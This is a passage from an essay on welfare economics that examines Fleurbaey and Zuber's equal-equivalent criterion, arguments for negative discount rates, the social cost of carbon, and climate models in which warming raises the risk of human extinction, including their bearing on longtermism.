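Their own criterion can bring the dismal result back or reverse it. If the equal equivalent is about the same in every future, perhaps because every future contains many very poor people, the result can return even when the utility of consumption behaves well, as long as society treats lifting people above the minimum as infinitely urgent. The outcome can be very different when the equal equivalent varies. In one of their examples, h is a logarithm and consumption grows or shrinks at a constant but uncertain rate. The discount rate then stays finite if humanity's horizon is long enough, however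 severe the possible declines are, and it approaches the highest possible growth rate as the horizon lengthens. With ρ at 0.5 and a beneficiary four generations away, the horizon has to exceed about 16 generations.

The criterion gives people four generations from now more weight if consumption keeps growing than if it keeps shrinking, because a person's position relative to other generations affects their weight. If consumption keeps growing, they are poor compared with nearly all of their descendants. If it keeps shrinking, they are poor, but later generations are poorer still.

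Fleurbaey and Zuber admit that this "may seem disturbing", but reply that policymakers seldom have to choose between helping one poor person in a thriving world and helping one in a declining world. Flood defences, for instance, help many badly off people when things go wrong, which may be enough to make them better than a transport link that is useful only when things go well. This is reasonable as a point about policy, but the underlying verdict is still odd for a theory motivated by concern for the worst off.

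### The case for a negative rate

The 2013 argument about climate policy needs much less of this framework, and a utilitarian could accept most of it. It begins by rejecting the market rate of return as the discount rate. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach had defended that rate because money spent on the climate could earn the market return elsewhere. Fleurbaey and Zuber answer that a rate based on social welfare also takes account of alternative investments and, unlike the market rate, can be used to determine how much to invest for future generations. Gollier (2012), in *The debate on discounting*, thinks the market approach is right when green projects displace productive capital and the ethical approach is right when people pay for the projects by consuming less.

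The next premise is that the discount rate depends on who pays and who benefits. Suppose the payer consumes 50,000 a year and the beneficiary will consume 5,000 a year a hundred years from now. With an η of 1.5, a unit of consumption is worth about 32 times (10^1.5) as much to the beneficiary as to the payer. Without pure time preference, spreading that factor over a hundred years gives a discount rate of about −3.4% a year. Giving up a dollar is then worthwhile if it brings the beneficiary a little over three cents.

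That figure is sensitive to the poorest people who bear any of the cost, because their losses have great weight too. In the example, moving a tenth of the cost to poorer people changes the rate considerably:

| Who pays today | Discount rate over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Everyone who pays consumes 50,000 | −3.4% |
| A tenth of the cost falls on people at 5,000 | −2.0% |
| A tenth of the cost falls on people at 1,000 | +0.1% |

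Fleurbaey and Zuber prove a general version of this for the very long run. If everyone bears at least some minimum share of the costs and benefits, the rate depends on the worst-off payer, the worst-off beneficiary and how the returns vary between futures. *Pour des taux d'escompte équitables* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2012) illustrates the point with a simulation in RICE-2010, a model of the climate and regional economies. The argument for a negative rate therefore holds only if the poorest future beneficiaries are poorer than the poorest people paying now. Climate policy can help meet this condition by sparing today's poor the cost.

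Uncertainty about growth can also lower the discount rate. Suppose that consumption is equally likely to grow by 2% a year or to shrink by 1%, and η is again 1.5. The discount rate would be 3% in the first future and −1.5% in the second. The overall rate depends on the expected value of a future unit of consumption, not on the average of these two rates. After a hundred years, a unit is worth about 0.05 present units if consumption has grown and 4.5 if it has shrunk. The average is about 2.3, which corresponds to a discount rate of −0.8%. Over longer periods, the bad future accounts for even more of the average, and the rate approaches −1.5%.

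Finally, climate policies may have their highest returns in those bad futures, since cutting emissions prevents more damage if warming is severe. The discount rate on the example project's expected return falls to −1.2% if the project returns three times as much in the bad future as in the good one, and is about −0.1% if it returns three times as much in the good future. Climate policies would not return most in bad futures if damage were greatest in rich ones, which have more to lose and may also have emitted more.

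### Are future people richer, and is 2% enough?

The discount rate can be negative even if future people will on average be richer than people today. In the example with two futures, average consumption after a hundred years is nearly four times today's level, but the discount rate is still negative because a dollar is worth so much more to people in the poor future.

The probability of that future does matter. If the chance that consumption will shrink is 1% instead of 50%, the discount rate after a hundred years is about 2.4%, and it stays positive for roughly three centuries. A result about the very long run may therefore have little bearing on the period in which most climate policies have their effects. Fleurbaey and Zuber conclude only that a negative rate "may be justified", which is more cautious than their title.

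Expert opinion favours a positive rate. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for a rate of 2%, which most economists also accept. Gollier recommends between 1% and 2% for benefits in the distant future, adjusted for each project's risk. At 2%, a dollar today must return about $7.24 in a hundred years.

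This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 2% rate is meant for society as a whole, while the −3.4% rate applies to a transfer from a particular rich person to a particular poor one. Nesje and colleagues also put the experts' views into DICE, a standard model of the climate and the world economy, and obtained policies in line with the United Nations' climate targets, so ambitious climate policy does not need a negative discount rate.

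Expressing priority to the poor as a yearly rate is also a problem because the rate depends on when the beneficiary lives. If the beneficiary at 5,000 lived two hundred years from now instead of one hundred, the rate would be −1.7% instead of −3.4%, although a dollar would still be worth 32 times as much to them. Weighting the dollar directly by the person's consumption would be clearer.

### The case for adding up expected well-being

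A more basic objection to the equal-equivalent criterion itself is that it can go against what everyone affected prefers. Suppose two people can each have a well-being of 40 for certain, or let a coin decide which of them gets 20 and which gets 80. Each has an expected well-being of 50 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the equal equivalent after the toss is 32, so the criterion favors the sure 40.

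Fleurbaey and Zuber defend this by pointing out that everyone knows there will be a loser. The two people agree to the toss only because they don't know who will lose, and their agreement will end as soon as they find out. The economist John Harsanyi took the opposite view in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society respects every preference that everyone shares, then society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

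Dean Spears and Zuber's *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2023) extends the case for additive rules to choices in which both people's well-being and their existence are uncertain. One of its theorems combines some basic axioms with a new condition that, of two possible people, it is better to give the higher level of well-being to the one more likely to exist. Together, these imply that society should maximise the expected sum of well-being above a critical level, possibly after transforming well-being to favour the badly off.

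A defender of the equal-equivalent or rank-based criteria would reject the new condition. Suppose Ann has a 60% chance of existing, in a future with 999 other people at well-being level 10, and Bob has a 40% chance, in a future with one other person at 10. We must choose which of them would live at 80 and which at 20. The condition assigns 80 to Ann. Both criteria assign it to Bob, because Ann's well-being hardly affects the equal equivalent of a thousand people, and under rank-discounting with β at 0.99 she would have almost no weight above 999 worse-off people. Someone who thinks it should not matter how many others exist will find that result hard to accept.

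Johan Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Utilitarianism is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023), start from weaker assumptions about risk, without assuming that society maximises expected utility. They require that a policy be better if its outcome is better in every possible future. They add a limited principle that improving the chances of a person who is certain to exist makes things better. With some further axioms, these requirements again lead to an expected sum. The equal-equivalent criterion satisfies the requirement about society, so its defender would have to reject the principle about individuals.

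Fleurbaey and Zuber resist this because they think one person's prospects cannot be evaluated separately from other people's. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and Bob will have a good life if it rains and a bad one if it doesn't. Ann can have either the same gamble or the opposite one. If inequality is bad, Ann should get the same gamble as Bob. If Bob's good life depended on dry weather instead, Ann's should too. An additive rule must rank Ann's two gambles equally in both cases, because her chances of a good life are the same with either gamble.

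Additive rules can still favour the badly off by transforming well-being before adding it up, but they can then override preferences about risk that everyone shares. Suppose two people can choose between a sure 40 each and a coin toss that gives both of them 20 or both of them 80. They prefer the toss, and no inequality can result. With h(w) = −1/w, an additive rule values the toss the same as a sure 32 each, so it ranks the sure 40 higher. The equal-equivalent criterion follows their preference for the toss. The choice is thus between ignoring inequality in well-being, overriding people's attitudes to risk even when they share the same fate, and letting the evaluation of one person's prospects depend on everyone else's. The theorems make these drawbacks precise, and someone who cares strongly about inequality could reasonably accept the last one.

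### The social cost of carbon

Governments use many of these judgements when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists divide the loss in expected social welfare from the extra tonne by the social value of one more dollar of consumption today. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, attributes much of the volatility in the estimates to differences in discount rates, and says that choosing a rate is an ethical matter that climate science cannot settle.

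Marc Fleurbaey, Zuber and six co-authors argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2019) that the debate about discounting is too narrow, and that inequality, risk and population ethics are just as important. The effect of inequality is clear in a simple case, where a tonne's only effect is that someone who consumes $5,000 loses $10 in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 2%, the social cost of that tonne is $1.38. With an η of 1.5 and no pure time preference, it is about $316 if measured in dollars taken from a person who now consumes $50,000, but only $10 if measured in dollars taken from one who now consumes $5,000. An estimate that gives extra weight to the poor is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose dollar is the unit.

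Risk matters because damage in a poor future counts for more than the same damage in a rich one. Population ethics matters if emissions change how many people live. Under additive rules, the discount rate does not depend on the critical level, but the critical level helps determine how good or bad it is to gain or lose a life, so it can change the social cost of carbon.

Most global models used to evaluate climate policy have treated everyone in a country or region as equally rich. In *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy* (2025), Marie Young-Brun, Zuber and colleagues built a model that distributes income, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions among households within each country. They compared policies that all limit warming to 2°C but share the burden differently. Carbon taxes raised global welfare and reduced inequality when governments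 redistributed the revenue. The largest gains came from a uniform tax combined with equal payments to everyone in the world. Compensating countries for climate damage also raised welfare substantially and required only a modest share of the revenue.

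## Extinction risk, climate policy and longtermism

Comparing ways to share the cost of a 2 °C limit assumes that later generations will exist. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017), Méjean, Pottier, Zuber and Fleurbaey built a climate model in which severe warming can end humanity, so the choice between average and total utilitarianism can change which policy is best. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre associated with longtermism, later issued the paper in its own series, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2020.

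### A model in which warming can end humanity

Suppose humanity dies out after some generation, and N people have lived between now and then. The value of that history is

N^(φ−1) Σ nₜ (u(cₜ) − u(c̄)),

where nₜ is the size of generation t, cₜ is each member's consumption and c̄ is a consumption threshold. The function u flattens out faster when inequality aversion, η, is higher. The population weight, φ, is 1 for total utilitarianism and 0 for average utilitarianism. In between, a history with a given average is worth more if more people live in it, but less than proportionally. Nobody knows when extinction will come, so the value of a policy is the expected value over all possible dates.

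This formula has no pure time preference, but it still discounts the future. Under total utilitarianism, a generation's weight is the probability that it will exist. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, people living a hundred years from now get about 90% of the weight of people today, just as if the δ in the Ramsey formula were 0.1%. A lower φ adds to the discount by giving people less weight in longer histories. If the population is constant, average utilitarianism gives people a hundred years away only about a quarter of today's weight. (Fleurbaey, Méjean and colleagues, in *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, a summary for general readers, describe concern for population size as raising the discount rate, but the proof in the paper shows that it lowers it.)

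The hazard rate in the model starts at 0.1% a year, a figure from the Stern Review, and rises by b for each degree of warming above 1 °C. If the world stayed at 2 °C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving that century would be 90% with b at zero, 82% with b at 10⁻³ and 33% with b at 10⁻². Méjean and colleagues compare three emission paths: no abatement, a limit of 3 °C and a limit of 2 °C. They have to run the model for at least 10,000 years because a shorter run leaves out much of the benefit of survival, which can make a policy of no abatement look best when it is not.

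### Which path is best?

They first leave out ordinary climate damage, so cutting emissions has a cost and its only benefit is a lower risk of extinction. With φ at 1 and η at 2, doing no abatement is best if b is zero, but the 3 °C path is better at every positive b they test, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻².

If b is 10⁻⁷, the smallest of these risks, abatement that keeps the world two degrees cooler permanently lengthens humanity's expected future of about a thousand years by only ten weeks.

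With ordinary damage included, the best path depends on both ethical parameters. These are the results at b = 10⁻⁶, with a row for no climate-related extinction risk at the top:

| | η from 0.5 to 1 | η from 1.5 to 2.5 | η from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, φ = 0, 0.1 or 1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | No abatement |
| φ = 0 (average) | 2 °C | 3 °C | No abatement |
| φ = 0.1 | 2 °C | 3 °C | 2 °C |
| φ = 1 (total) | 2 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |

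The top row shows the standard result from the economics of discounting. Because future people are richer, high inequality aversion favours sparing the present generation the cost of abatement. At b = 10⁻⁶, an average utilitarian makes the same choices as if warming posed no extinction risk. But a φ of only 0.1 changes the choice at high inequality aversion from no abatement to the strictest path.

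Once the risk is large enough, it matters more than φ. From b = 10⁻⁴ upwards, the 2 °C path ranks higher for every combination tested, including those with average utilitarianism. At b = 10⁻⁷ under total utilitarianism, the 3 °C path ranks higher at η = 2 and η = 3.5, but the 2 °C path ranks higher at η = 3, which suggests that the two are nearly tied.

### Why inequality aversion works in both directions

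In the revised version of *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) attribute the reversal to two effects. Higher inequality aversion reduces both the welfare loss from lower consumption today and the welfare gain from a lower risk of extinction. As inequality aversion rises, the gain at first shrinks faster than the loss, then more slowly.

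A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose people today consume ten times the threshold c̄, and people in the distant future will consume a hundred times as much as people today. How many people today would have to lose 1% of their consumption for a year to cancel out the value of one extra year of life for a future person?

| | η = 0.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | 1,800 | 99 | 50 |
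| φ = 0.1 | 1,814 | 189 | 545 |
| φ = 1 | 1,937 | 999 | 5,000 |

When η is low, the future person's wealth makes their life extremely valuable. Raising η to 2 removes most of that value. When η is above 2, a 1% loss for someone well above the threshold hardly matters, but adding a life above the threshold still matters a great deal.

Average utilitarianism lacks this last effect because its ranking does not depend on c̄. An extra life is good only if it raises the average. Extinction is bad on this view because it prevents future generations from raising the average with their wealth, but that wealth adds almost no welfare when η is high.

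On this calculation, if φ is 1 and η is 2, one year of future life outweighs about a thousand years of a 1% loss. Ten weeks of human existence therefore outweigh a 1% loss to everyone for two centuries.

### Choosing a carbon budget

*When opposites attract*, a 2019 conference draft by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, uses the same welfare formula to rank 250 carbon budgets instead of only three paths. Each budget is the total emissions allowed between 2015 and 2250. The budgets range from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is consistent with 1.5 °C of warming, to 5,800 billion, which would bring more than 6 °C.

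Even the smallest risk has a large effect on the optimal budget. With η at 2.5 and φ at 0.5, raising b from zero to 10⁻⁷ cuts the budget from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. With b at 10⁻⁷ and η at 3, moving from average to total utilitarianism cuts it from 5,000 to less than 1,600 billion. If b is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the smallest budget is best under every ethical view in the draft. But at b = 0.1 the optimal budget grows again, which Méjean and colleagues call a "doom effect", because future generations are so unlikely to exist that the planner might as well let people consume now.

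Méjean, Pottier and colleagues published *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* in 2023. It describes the catastrophe as a sharp decline in population and consumption, whereas the draft described it as extinction. The main finding is still that people with very low and very high inequality aversion can both support strict climate policy. The researchers suggest that this could help opposing sides agree. That seems right for anyone who gives population size some weight, but a strict average utilitarian with high inequality aversion would support strict policy only if the risk was fairly large. People with moderate inequality aversion would also want a looser carbon budget than those at either extreme.

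### Aversion to an early collapse

Total utilitarianism with expected values is neutral about risk to the total. It ranks a certain total well-being of 100 equal to a coin toss between zero and 200. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, study a planner who dislikes such gambles. If S is total well-being up to the date of a collapse, the planner gives it the value

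(1 − e^(−kS)) / k,

where a higher k means more risk aversion. With k at 0.01, the certain 100 is worth about 63 and the coin toss about 43.

Bommier and colleagues compare this planner, who has no pure time preference, with a standard one who discounts future well-being by 1.5% a year. They choose k so that both planners would run almost the same economy if emissions did not affect the risk of collapse. Market interest rates in such an economy therefore cannot show which planner is right.

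The two planners differ sharply once emissions do raise the risk. The social value of catastrophic risk reduction is how much consumption a planner would give up for a lower hazard rate. If consumption and the hazard rate stay constant, this value is 1 + 0.015/p times as high for the risk-averse planner as for the standard one, where p is the hazard rate. The ratio is 16 if p is 0.1% a year, and about 1,500 if p is 0.001%, the base rate Bommier and colleagues use. In their simulations, replacing the standard planner with the risk-averse one tightens climate policy about as much as multiplying the climate-related part of the hazard rate by 100.

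Most of this gap depends on time preference. When Bommier and colleagues lower the standard planner's rate of time preference from 1.5% to 0.1% and adjust k to match, the two planners choose similar policies, mainly because the standard planner becomes much stricter. Someone who already rejects pure time preference would therefore support most of the extra caution without any special aversion to risk. The collapse in the main simulations is also milder than extinction, since people survive with about 85% less consumption.

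### How much depends on assumptions

There are no data for estimating b. Méjean and colleagues set its lower limit a few orders of magnitude below the base hazard rate, and chose its upper limit on the grounds that 10 °C of further warming would not make extinction certain. They acknowledge that many people may consider extinction through climate change highly unlikely. Their analysis assumes that b is positive, so the results cannot show that it is.

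The hazard rate also depends only on temperature. A society that is a hundred times richer might be much better at surviving a hot climate, which would reduce the benefit of early abatement. In the 2017 model, warming can cause extinction but cannot merely reduce the population. Everyone in a generation consumes the same amount, and the savings rate is 25.8% under every policy. A planner with high inequality aversion might prefer to save less, so that later generations would not be so much richer than people today.

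If people today consumed only twice the consumption threshold instead of ten times the threshold, the figure of 5,000 in the second table would fall to 200. The case for strict policy at high inequality aversion therefore depends on people today consuming far more than the threshold.

### The longtermist argument from numbers

Beyond saying that climate policy should guard against extinction, longtermists argue that few ways of helping people today could do as much good as a small reduction in extinction risk. Perhaps ten trillion people could live in the future, far more than are alive now. If their lives would be good, and every extra good life adds the same value, then reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth ten million lives. Zuber and his co-authors do not discuss this argument in their papers on extinction, so the implications below are drawn from their criteria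 and are not views he has stated.

Under total utilitarianism, a future with a thousand times as many equally good lives is a thousand times as valuable. The argument still needs an assumption about risk. At a constant hazard rate of p a year, humanity can expect to last about 1/p years, so removing this year's risk completely adds p × 1/p, or one year, whatever p is. An extra year of humanity's existence is worth a lot, but not an astronomical amount. The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for a century and 0.001% afterwards, removing this year's risk adds about 90 years. A lasting reduction in risk is also worth much more, and in the climate model, cooler temperatures reduce risk for as long as they last.

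The lower φ is, the less population size matters. If average welfare stays the same, multiplying the number of people by a thousand makes a history about 32 times as valuable at φ = 0.5, and about twice as valuable at φ = 0.1. At high inequality aversion, φ = 0.1 was still enough to justify the 2 °C path. A person can therefore support costly action against extinction without believing that the number of future lives outweighs everything else.

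Under average utilitarianism, survival is good only if future people will be better off than the average. How much the number of future people matters depends on who else is included in that average. Suppose a hundred billion people have already lived, at an average well-being of 10, and future people will live at 50. The next billion people raise the average by about 0.4, and two billion raise it by almost twice as much. So for small additions, value grows nearly in proportion to the number of people added, as it would under a critical-level rule with the level at 10. But ten trillion people would raise the average only to 49.6, and no number could raise it above 50. If the average also includes the countless animals that have lived, ten trillion people may be a small addition, and the argument from numbers is again much stronger.

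### Ranking people who may never exist

Rank-discounting limits the value of extra lives more strictly. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, extend the rule to uncertain futures, developing a working paper from 2014. They treat a person who might have a good or a bad life as two possible people, each with some probability of existing. Someone with a 30% chance of existing takes up 0.3 of a rank. The value of a prospect is

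∫ βʳ (u(x(r)) − u(c)) dr,

where x(r) is the well-being of whoever is at position r in the line, and r runs from zero to the expected number of people. If the expected number is always one, the rule becomes a version of rank-dependent expected utility, a theory of choice under risk that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. As β approaches 1, the rule approaches the Stern Review's practice of discounting by the risk of extinction alone.

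For β below 1, later generations that are better off get less weight both because they may not exist and because they rank higher. At β = 0.999999999, the higher of Spears and Stefánsson's two values, all the weights together add up to about one billion. If eight billion people exist and everyone has the same well-being, ten trillion future people then add only 0.03% to the total value. Including past people who were worse off would reduce that share further. A large existing population therefore makes rank-discounting less sensitive to future numbers, whereas it makes averaging more sensitive to them. With β still closer to 1, the future would count for more, much as it does under total utilitarianism.

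If future people are worse off than we are, their survival can make things worse. Suppose eight billion people live now with a well-being of 50, and ten trillion could follow with a well-being of 40. With u(x) = x, c at zero and the same β, the value is about 50 billion without the future people and 40 billion with them. The rule therefore ranks extinction above a long future of lives well worth living, as does average utilitarianism. Asheim and Zuber accept a similar "stark conclusion", that if well-being falls over time, it might be better to increase the risk of extinction. They suggest that counting parents' concern for their descendants as part of well-being could soften this conclusion. That would help if people cared enough about having successors, but the rule would still give no weight to survival apart from its effect on well-being.

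The rule doesn't penalize gambles on extinction either. If everyone has the same well-being, only the expected number of people matters, so ten billion people for certain are just as good as a coin toss between twenty billion and none. Bommier and colleagues' risk-averse planner would reject that coin toss.

Rank-discounting fits better with a longtermism that aims to prevent terrible future lives. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that ten trillion people will live at a welfare level of −50, while everyone else lives at 50. The expected number of people at −50 is ten billion. They take the lowest ranks and so receive more than 99.99% of the weight, even though that future will almost certainly not happen.

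But the limit on total weight also causes a problem here. Halving the chance of the terrible future achieves less than 1% of the gain from eliminating it, because an expected five billion miserable people still receive almost all the weight. Under total utilitarianism, halving the risk achieves half the gain, which seems far more sensible for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Asheim and Zuber also point out that the rule can lead to inconsistent plans. Possible people keep their ranks even after it becomes clear that they will never exist. If a planner then drops them from the calculation, the weights of everyone above them change, and the planner may want to abandon a policy that looked best at the start. If the planner keeps them, choices depend on futures that can no longer happen. Asheim and Zuber leave open which of these to accept.

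Fleurbaey and Zuber's equal-equivalent criterion avoids this use of possible people because it evaluates each future separately before averaging. It can still limit the value of larger populations. In the form aₙ(E − c₀), the value of survival is bounded if aₙ has an upper limit and the equal equivalent E does not grow without limit, but unbounded if aₙ is the square root of n. The longtermist argument from the number of future people therefore depends on the choice of aₙ, which the axioms leave open.
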